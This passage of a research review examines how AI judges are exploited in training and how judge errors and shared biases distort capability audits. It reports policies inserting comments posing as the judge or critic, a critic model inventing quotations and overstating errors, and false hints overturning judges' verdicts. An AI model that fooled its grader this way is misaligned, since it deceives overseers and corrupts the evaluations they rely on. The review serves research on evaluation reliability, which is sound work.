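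In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments into its solutions that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. Such comments were in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a real critic, Alice didn't learn to insert these comments, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

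The critic seems to need to learn alongside the policy. In preliminary tests, a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than the baseline's. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest a reason in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They think strong training against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents this. In every set-up they tried, a policy trained with the judge alone learned to exploit it.

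Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler changes without a critic. When the judge compared two solutions, reward hacking happened faster because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, the peak was lower and the decline was faster.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob can fool the judge too. In early tests without a word limit, Bob began writing much longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward when Bob exceeded the limit. The limit worked, but it may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues believe that without a restriction like this, debate training will normally end with the judge being fooled.

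Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an honest reviewer. The standard prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training Bob often did. This became rare because Bob got more reward when Alice lost. Bob instead pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and made trivial complaints about the wording of the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this behavior in principle, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a lawyer who must argue one side. But they were disappointed that Bob also relied on capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors.

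These problems were worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply in a third turn made this judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a single criticism. The extra turn had no benefit with the normal judge.

Teaching a critic to help the judge is also difficult. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, but Bob improved only slowly. A version of Bob trained to give the verdict directly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, so Bob's difficulty was in persuading the judge.

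The results may not apply outside mathematics. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, and a critic can point to the step that went wrong. If the critic calls a letter of condolence too formal, there may be no fact that settles it, and the judge may side with the more persuasive argument. The evidence is also mixed within mathematics. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Wells and others in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge. They attribute the difference partly to easier problems, which left the policy little room to improve.

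### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A larger judge | More computing power | The policy still exploits it, only later |
| A judge that reasons | A stronger judge's written reasoning, and at least as much computing power as the policy | The policy can learn to fool both judges |
| Ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts | A rubric and a capable judge | The judge's biases remain |
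| Training on examples of bias | A list of biases and a way to check the examples | Biases missing from the list, and possible overcorrection |
| A critic | Longer training and limits on what the critic writes | Exploitation by the critic, and tasks without clear answers |

The cheaper remedies described earlier also have limitations. A majority vote of five judges still makes the errors that most of them share, and rewarding the model's own majority answer works only when answers are short enough to match. Su's simpler judge prompt hasn't been compared directly with the original, and the detection agent built by Wang and colleagues examined logs of completed runs.

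A developer can also use a judge only to pick the best of several answers (best-of-n selection), without training on its scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the answer picked from four scored an average of 7.8 points higher than a single answer on a 100-point scale, and the answer picked from 40 scored 17.2 points higher. The judge could read the same rubric as the final grader, which made choosing easier than it would often be in practice. This method doesn't train the model to exploit the judge, but the developer pays for the extra answers every time someone uses the model.

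Wahi recommends a different safeguard, letting automatic checks overrule the judge. Wahi used a language model to improve another model's instructions, with a judge scoring the results. In one case, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23% to 80% because the new instructions added terms the judge rewarded, but the model became no better at finding problems in contracts. Over about 50 rounds, automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including six that lowered the pass rate. These checks can catch a broken format or an instruction to read forbidden files, but they can't determine whether an explanation is good.

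All of these remedies are easiest to test on tasks with known answers, where developers least need a judge. For tasks without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small judge and checking the results with a more powerful one. Liu and colleagues did this, and their policies learned to fool the more powerful judge as well. Developers who use this approach would still need people to read a sample of the answers.

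## How judge errors distort capability audits

A capability audit turns a model's answers into a published score in several steps, and most of them can introduce errors. For example, a test might ask whether a photographed machine part is defective. The model writes a reply, and a program or a judge works out which option the model chose. That choice counts as correct if it matches the answer key. The auditor then averages the results across all questions and reports a score, say 62%.

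The judge's role depends on the task. On a multiple-choice test, it may only extract the answer, for example by reading "I can see no damage" as "not defective". On other tasks, it compares the answer with a reference or applies a rubric. If the model under test is an agent, which uses tools to work through a task in many steps, the judge reads a record of those steps and may also inspect the files the agent left behind.

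### The measured score

On tasks with right and wrong answers, a judge can make two kinds of mistake: rejecting a right answer or accepting a wrong one. The audit's result depends on how often it makes each:

measured score = true accuracy × true-accept rate + (1 − true accuracy) × false-accept rate

The true-accept rate is the share of right answers that the judge marks as correct. Suppose two models are both right 40% of the time, but model B formats its wrong answers better, so the judge accepts more of B's wrong answers. If the true-accept rate is the same for both models, the audit will score B higher even though the two are equally accurate.

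| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| True-accept rate | 95% | 95% |
| False-accept rate | 10% | 30% |
| Points from right answers | 38 | 38 |
| Points from wrong answers | 6 | 18 |
| Measured score | 44% | 56% |

The whole 12-point gap comes from wrong answers. Formatting could have caused it, but so could a judge's bias toward its own model family.

A larger test set doesn't help, because averaging over more questions reduces chance error but not bias. With 100 questions, the typical chance error in the difference between the two scores is about 7 points, so a careful auditor might treat a 12-point gap as inconclusive. With 10,000 questions, the chance error is only 0.7 points, so the same gap looks conclusive even though the models are equally accurate.

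Even a judge with the same error rates for every model can overrate some models and underrate others. With the rates for model A, a model that is 40% accurate scores 44%, while one that is 90% accurate scores 86.5%. The two kinds of error cancel out at an accuracy of about 67%. The judge still ranks the two models correctly, but it shrinks the true difference between them from 50 points to 42.5.

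### Text-matching rules on image questions

Many audits use fixed rules instead of judge models, but these rules can make the same two kinds of mistake. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (November 2026), Hasan and Lwowski examined the official scoring code of eight benchmarks that ask questions about images. They applied different scoring rules to the same stored answers from five small open models, so any change in score came from the rules.

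One of the benchmarks, MMAD, asks about defects in industrial products. Its scoring rule picks the option whose spelling is closest to the model's reply, however weak the resemblance. When a model replied only "The object is a nail", which doesn't answer the question, the rule picked "Yes", the correct option. The table compares this rule with one that counts unclear replies as wrong.

| Model | Replies without a clear option letter | Score if these count as wrong | Score under MMAD's rule |
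|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 29% | 44.4% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37% | 52.2% | 74.1% |

The other three models always gave a clear letter, so the choice of rule didn't affect them.

A similar rule lowered Llama's score by 19 points on PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions, and raised Pixtral's by about 7.5. Most of Llama's loss came from clear replies, because PMC-VQA's rule also runs on those. On 153 of 600 questions, Llama gave the right letter and the rule replaced it with a different option. The paper's tables show that this 19-point loss and a 22-point gain on another benchmark are both Llama's, though the paper describes them as changes to two different models.

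To find out what the models had answered, human readers labeled 130 MMAD replies, most of them unclear, without seeing the answer key. MMAD's rule had accepted all 11 of Pixtral's right answers in this sample, but also 40 of the model's other 54 replies, a false-accept rate of 74%. For Llama, the rate was 60%. Counting every unclear reply as wrong would also be inaccurate, because 17% of them gave the right answer in words, such as "No."

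A judge model was much better than the rules at recognizing which option a reply chose. Claude Opus 4.8 read the same 130 replies and agreed with the human label on 127. MathVista, another of the benchmarks, uses a language model to extract the answer before applying a similar matching rule. This extraction step cut the rule's effect on the score from 10 points to 0.9. But grading an explanation is harder than recognizing a chosen option, so these results don't measure how well judges do on open-ended work.

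Models that follow the required format can still get the wrong score. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking always gave a clear letter, but it often repeated the options while reasoning. The model scored 78.4% with the 11 of MMAD's 13 scoring programs that use the last letter they find, and 68.9% with the two that use the first.

Turning a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one usually means replacing a scoring rule with a judge. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked models nearly identical questions in both forms. Scores on the open-ended version were 19.6 points higher for sycophancy and 4.8 points higher for social bias, but 9.2 points lower for general knowledge. These differences combine the effects of question format and scorer, which the experiment can't separate. A second comparison changed only the scorer. If Gringras had identified refusals with a keyword rule instead of a judge,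 four of five exploratory findings would have changed, and some would have reversed.

### What caused the low physics scores

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) investigated why leading models did badly on physics benchmarks when physicists found them capable in practice. Physicists reviewed questions from six benchmarks, mostly questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong on. They attributed 308 apparent errors to three sources.

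| Benchmark | Original scorer | Faulty question or reference answer | Right answer marked wrong | Model's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | Judge | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| UGPhysics | Rule and judge | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | Rule | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rule | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| CMT-Benchmark | Judge | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | External service | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

Judge models explain little of the gap. Faulty questions and reference answers account for 194 of the 308 cases, and correct answers marked wrong account for another 95. Of those 95, 88 were on the two benchmarks scored only by rules, not by a judge model. For example, PHYBench's rule gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

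The rule for PRISM-Physics rejected most right answers. It accepted 26 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 100 answers, and the physicists found that 48 of the 74 it rejected were right. Even if all 26 accepted answers were right, its true-accept rate was only 26 / (26 + 48), or 35%.

The judges' small share of the errors doesn't prove that they were accurate. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, only 12 of the rejected questions were sound, and the judge had rejected a right answer in four of them. That is too few cases to estimate an error rate.

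After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but we can learn almost nothing about the judge from this increase. The researchers removed the 86 faulty questions and kept 116. If the model had scored zero on all 86, removing them alone would have raised its score to 82.3%.

CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers used the same judging procedure before and after correcting the benchmark and kept 49 of its 50 questions. They repaired 29 of those 49, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. A better judge wouldn't have fixed the original errors, because a judge that correctly applies a wrong reference answer will still reject right answers.

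The largest unexplained difference is on CritPt, a set of research-style problems. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, had reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% on 56 of these before repairing any questions. The missing 14 can't explain the gap, because the model would have scored 66% overall even if it had failed them all. But the official reference answers weren't available, so the researchers worked out their own. The fault could therefore lie in either the official answers or the official scoring.

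The review was much better at finding scores that were too low than too high. On the first four benchmarks in the table, the physicists examined all 250 rejected questions and none of the 252 accepted ones, so they couldn't find wrong answers that the scorers had accepted. A judge also produced the corrected scores, and any wrong answers it accepted would have raised them. The exact corrected scores are therefore less certain than the evidence against the matching rules, which is strong because anyone can check that two formulas are equal.

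### Strict judges and new versions

A judge that gives grades instead of right-or-wrong verdicts can be systematically strict or lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this in August 2026 by having 12 judges score the same 977 student practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human graders and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a difference of 219 points.

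Checking only how well each judge's scores correlated with the human scores would have missed the 219-point spread between judges, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay. The correlations for all 12 judges were between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores are an imperfect standard, since each essay came with one score and no information about who gave it, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on them.

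On four sets of English essays, the average scores from the most lenient and strictest of 11 judges differed by 15% to 33% of the scale. The average scores from two trained human graders differed by about 1%. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but by a fairer measure of spread, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human graders.

Severity can also change when a developer updates a judge model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

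| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The essays were the same each time, so none of these changes reflects better or worse writing. The changes also go in both directions, even within the Claude Sonnet family, so an auditor can't assume that newer judges are stricter.

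Suppose an auditor graded last year's model with Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6. If the new model's essays deserved 100 points more, and changing judges shifted scores as much as it did for the student essays, the new model would appear 33 points worse. Regrading the old essays with the new judge would reveal the problem. Going back to the old judge may be impossible; Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study.

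Severity may also depend on how good the work is. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is an artifact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human graders overrated. A check on the English essays, which had two independent human scores, avoided this problem. The same pattern appeared in two of the four sets, with no clear pattern in one and the opposite pattern in the other. Where the pattern holds, a judge makes strong and weak models look more alike than they are.

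### False hints to judges of agents

A judge of agents can have its own tools, so it can query a database or run a program before giving a verdict. In November 2026, *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether being able to check the facts helps judges resist misleading hints. It used four judges and about 980 records of agents' work, including file organization, database changes and software repairs. The datasets' automatic checks supplied the correct verdicts.

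Each judge first evaluated each record three times without a hint, then three times with a note claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The majority verdict counted in each case. The note's verdict was therefore correct only when the judge's original verdict was wrong.

| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Accuracy with notes |
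|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 62.8% |

Adding a note took Opus from the most accurate judge to the least accurate. Sonnet's overall accuracy hardly changed, but only because the true notes corrected about as many verdicts as the false ones made wrong. The effect varied a lot by task. False notes overturned 3% of Sonnet's correct verdicts on software repairs and 77% of Qwen's on one set of database tasks, though Qwen had only 47 correct verdicts on those tasks.

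The judge often found the right evidence and then disregarded it. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there but failed the agent, explaining that it was deferring to the expert. Brown and colleagues used a panel of three language models, including Opus 4.7 itself, to classify the overturned verdicts, so the percentages are approximate. The panel put 75% of Opus's overturned verdicts and 67% of Sonnet's in this category. The two other judges more often stopped checking too early or made up a reason for the new verdict.

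False notes claiming failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false notes claiming success. On the file tasks, the shares were 50% and 18%. The pattern held on three of the other four sets of tasks, but not on software repairs. In the equation for the measured score, a false claim of failure lowers the true-accept rate and a false claim of success raises the false-accept rate.

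Many auditors might unintentionally mislead a judge by passing on a reviewer's comment or the result of a first screening. Even a note from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident expert's note. So if a first screening wrongly fails one company's agents more often than another's, the final judge may repeat the error. The confident note still had about half its usual effect when the researchers placed it inside the record of the agent's steps, so an agent's own claims about its work might also influence the judge.

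Telling Sonnet not to rely on earlier reviews reduced the harmful changes by about 70%, but also reduced the helpful corrections by 60%. A simpler precaution is not to show the judge earlier verdicts.

### Levels, rankings, trends and thresholds

Absolute scores are the most vulnerable to judge errors, because any imbalance between the two kinds of error changes them. Even a perfect model scores only 95% if the judge accepts 95% of right answers. The problem was much larger on the physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 13% on PRISM-Physics before the corrections, which a reader would naturally take to mean that it couldn't do the physics.

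Judge errors distort rankings less than scores. If a judge has the same error rates for every model and is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, the models stay in the correct order. Hasan and Lwowski found no reliable change in the ranking when they varied only how the rules handled unclear replies, even though some scores moved by more than 20 points.

A judge can rank models incorrectly when its error rates differ between them. With the judge from our example, model A would need a true accuracy of about 54% to tie with model B at 40%. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol was 20 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro before the corrections and level with it afterward. The original rule probably failed to recognize GPT's way of writing formulas more often than Gemini's. However, this comparison somewhat favors GPT because the researchers removed faulty questions only if GPT had been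 marked wrong on them.

A single bad question can create a gap between close competitors. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested agents from six companies on 41 questions about financial documents and scored their answers with a text-matching rule. For one question, the answer key required a detail the question hadn't asked for. The rule accepted 12 of 36 answers, all from the three companies whose agents happened to mention that detail. Rerunning the scoring program would have given the same result, so reproducible scores can still be wrong.

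The main comparison in that study, which tested whether agents did worse when the relevant documents were mixed with many irrelevant ones, was also sensitive to bad questions. The drop in accuracy was statistically clear for four of the six agents with all 41 questions, but for only two after Sánchez removed two defective questions. Sánchez also reviewed 34 verdicts that an AI had changed from wrong to right when regrading the answers, and found that four of the changes were too lenient.

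Errors in both levels and rankings can distort trends over time. If model B is the successor to model A, the audit will show a 12-point improvement even though accuracy hasn't changed. Using the same judge for both models doesn't prevent this, because their wrong answers differ in style. If the auditor has also switched to a new version of the judge, any change in how strictly it grades also affects the measured improvement.

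A threshold can turn a modest scoring error into a wrong decision. If a developer requires extra safeguards for scores above 50%, model B triggers them and the equally capable model A doesn't. The effect depends on how many results are near the threshold and how far off the judge's scores are. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite.

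Which kind of judge error is more dangerous depends on what the threshold is for. In a test of whether a medical model is accurate enough to use, a judge that accepts wrong answers could let an unsafe model through. A judge that rejects right answers could do the same in a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, because the model would look less capable than it is.

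## When the audit shares the training judge's bias

To measure what training achieved, an auditor scores the model before and after training and subtracts. Any part of the audit judge's bias that is the same both times cancels out, but a change in it becomes part of the result:

measured gain = true gain + (average bias after training − average bias before training)

Suppose training raises the share of answers with headings from 20% to 80% and leaves true quality unchanged. If the audit judge adds 0.3 for headings, its average bias rises from 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the audit shows a gain of 0.18. With a judge that ignores headings, the audit would show no gain, and with one that subtracts 0.1 for them, it would show a loss of 0.06.

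An audit judge's biases can affect the measured gain only if they concern features that training has changed. Training makes the model produce more of the features that the training judge overrates. If the audit judge overrates the same features, these errors all push the measured gain upward.

Several of the training studies described above contain such false gains. Su's GPT-4o judge inflated scores on held-out questions as well as training questions. Wang and colleagues found that Arena-Hard scored a model damaged by a planted bias above an undamaged one. Liu and colleagues trained a policy that fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the policy's training.

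### Averaging several judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces a false gain only to the extent that the judges' biases differ. If three judges each add 0.3 for headings, the average false gain is 0.18, the same as with one judge alone. If their biases are instead +0.3, +0.1 and -0.1, the average bias is 0.1 and the false gain shrinks to 0.06.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for this. If J judges have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is ρ, then

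variance of the average error = variance of one judge's error × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the average of five judges still has 52% of a single judge's error variance, and adding more judges can't bring it below 40%. Averaging still helps somewhat. When Afrin and Shihab used judges to pick one of several answers to school mathematics problems, panels of five picked a right answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did.

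The shared part of the error can be large. When language models simulated people's answers to survey questions in *Wrong Together* (2026), 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the models. Simulating survey answers is a different task from judging, but the five-judge panel in Yue and Vance's experiment had a similar problem and rejected most of the right answers that its members rejected.

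### Why judges make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies can acquire the same bias in several ways. Their developers train them on much of the same web text. Developers also adjust their models with human preference data, which may contain the same biases, such as the preference for bold type described earlier, no matter who collects it. Many developers also train models on text or verdicts from other models, which can pass a preference directly from one model to another. The evidence is most direct for this last route, because researchers can control which model's text they train on.

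If two models made mistakes for unrelated reasons, they would often give different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using stored answers to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

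Some of this agreement may not come from shared training. Models can choose the same wrong option because it is more tempting than the others, and two models that give the same correct answer when the answer key is wrong are also counted as sharing an error. But shared origins did make some difference, since models from the same company agreed more often.

On Helm, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, but about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. So a stronger audit judge may make fewer errors than a weak one, but those errors may be more like the errors of other strong models.

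To see how this affects an audit, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly and no others. If both choose the same wrong option on 12 of the remaining 20 questions, the judge scores the weaker model at 72% instead of 60%. The judges in the study generally overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated stronger models because they marked some right answers wrong.

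### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel adds. Nine judges from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

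effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number of judges and the correlation is between their errors. It averaged 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than its best member (71.8%). In a simulation of judges with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

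Ambiguity may explain part of this result, but not all of it. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a set of preference pairs with fixed right answers.

Choosing judges from different companies barely lowered the correlation between them, which averaged about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* likewise found that mixing model families under one prompt did not make their errors independent.

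Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a lower correlation may not help much. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If the training judge and the audit judge each accept 20% of false claims, the share that gets past both is 4% when their errors are independent and 9.8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share only to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one judge with one that accepts 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%.

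The researchers found a similarly small benefit in an experiment with 15 open models from five families. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%).

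### When the judge's own text trained the model

A judge can also be related to the model under test through that model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a small "student" model to imitate each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

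The measure compares how often a student wins according to the judge that wrote its training data ("its own judge") and according to the other student's judge:

leakage score = (own judge's win rate − average of the two judges' win rates) / average of the two judges' win rates

The researchers average this over the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own judge and 40% under the other, the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%.

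With a Mistral 7B student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. For two evenly matched students, that score means each wins about 62% of the time with its own judge and 38% with the other. Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judges were related to the writers.

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
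| The writer had learned from the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Model from another series by the same company | 2.8% |

The judge's preferences therefore passed through an intermediate model almost unchanged. A developer who trains on text from an open model may not know which other models' text the open model was trained on, and so can't be sure which judges are unrelated to the developer's own model.

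The effect was much smaller when students learned from the writers' verdicts instead of their text. DPO on pairs that GPT-4o or Gemini had ranked gave a score of 5.2%. This DPO setup is the closest of the methods tested to training on a judge's rewards, but reinforcement learning can continue for much longer and keeps producing new answers for the judge to score.

The leakage score can detect only preferences that differ between two judges, so a low score doesn't prove that they are fair. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the scores were −0.1% and 1.7% with the two main student models. These scores could mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that both judges liked the same features and favored both students equally.

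The judges were poor at recognizing their students' answers when asked, but a small program trained to identify which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the answers' formatting lowered it to 9.8%, so much of the preference seems to have depended on style and formatting.

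Later work has added safeguards to evaluations. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares each judge with a control judge from another family when testing whether it favors related student models. It also tests whether a Claude judge favors models trained on Claude's text. Comparison with a control should detect a preference that the control lacks, but not one that both judges share.

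*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge's scores for training and another's for evaluation. Measured against the second judge's scores, a simple ranking model scored 0.771, while the more complex model it had learned from scored 0.577. The paper suggests that the complex model had learned quirks of the training judge. Separating the judges was useful here, but the paper acknowledges that the two language models involved, Yi-1.5 and Llama 3, probably share training data and social assumptions.

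### Preferences that models share and people don't

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which five models from four companies chose between descriptions written by people and by models. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time.

Any extra preference for a model's own text was too small to detect, averaging 1.9 percentage points across products, paper abstracts and films (uncertainty range −0.8 to 4.6). An auditor who chose a judge from another company to avoid self-preference would therefore still have a judge that preferred model-written text. The models are now old, so the size of the preference may have changed.

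*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, June 2026) looked for a shared view of model behavior. In the study, 25 models answered a questionnaire about their habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Three LLM judges then rated 2,500 of the models' answers to ordinary prompts, and 151 people rated 300 of the same answers. No judge rated models from its own company.

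The judges' ratings of each model's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its average word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Much of this gap may come from noise in the human ratings rather than a length bias in the judges. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.31, where 1 would mean no noise, which limits their correlation with anything else to about √0.31 = 0.56. Correcting for the noise would raise 0.44 to about 0.79, so people may respond to length nearly as much as the judges do.

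The other main result concerns responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Here, correcting for noise raises the human figure only to 0.26, and differences in length and formatting don't explain the link with the judges. Models may share an idea of a good assistant that affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others.

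The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04, uncorrected for testing several traits), and Contreras calls it "suggestive, not established". On the other four traits, self-descriptions were only weakly related to the judges' ratings. Still, a developer shouldn't treat a model's description of itself as independent support for a judge's verdict.

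### What makes an audit independent

The fall in the leakage score from 23.6% to 8.9% suggests that using a different model from the same family removes some of the shared bias. Using a different family may remove more, depending on the bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three favored longer answers, while Skywork, a reward model, did not. Skywork would therefore be a good choice for auditing a policy whose answers had grown longer, but it might not suit a policy that had learned to use more headings, since the Skywork reward models tested by Zhou and colleagues were vulnerable to formatting.

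How the training judge was itself trained also matters. When Liu and colleagues used an unmodified Qwen3-4B as the training judge, the scores it gave rose quickly but those from gpt-oss-120b rose only a little, so an audit with gpt-oss-120b would have exposed the problem. After they trained the same Qwen model on gpt-oss-120b's scores, policies trained with it scored well with both judges. The policy whose answers they inspected had learned to fool both judges. Similar policies also fooled GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b.

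Auditing with a different kind of evidence is safer than auditing with a different language model. A program that counts words or checks instructions doesn't have a language model's bias toward certain prose styles, and people don't share all of that bias. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. They held back two judges from different model families as reference measures. The two judges had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of reference could change which answers appeared better on the open-ended prompts.

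A correct answer key, where one exists, is the most independent measure. The step that compares answers with the key must also be independent. Su's judge saw the reference answers and still accepted many answers that didn't contain them.

A developer can also compromise the audit's independence by using it to choose which model to release. Training ten versions and releasing the one with the highest audit score, for example, is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. It favors versions that benefit from the audit judge's bias, even if the developer never used that judge's scores as rewards.

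### When agreement reflects quality

Judges may also agree because they recognize good work. If training improves a model, every competent judge should report a gain. In Kohli's experiment, the panel was right 91% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63% when at least one disagreed. Agreement was therefore useful evidence, though much weaker than nine independent votes would have been.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can't show whether quality improved or the judges share a bias. If three judges each report a gain of 0.18, quality may have risen by 0.18, or all three may have the same bias toward headings. The scores and the amount of disagreement between judges would be the same in either case, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the panel.

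*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) uses human ratings to examine why judges agree. It compares agreement among judges, among people, and between judges and people. If judges agree because they respond to the same quality that people do, a judge should agree with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. If judges agree with each other better than they agree with people, they share a standard that people don't.

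The researchers applied this test to five judges and three human raters, who scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between two raters.

| Quality being rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

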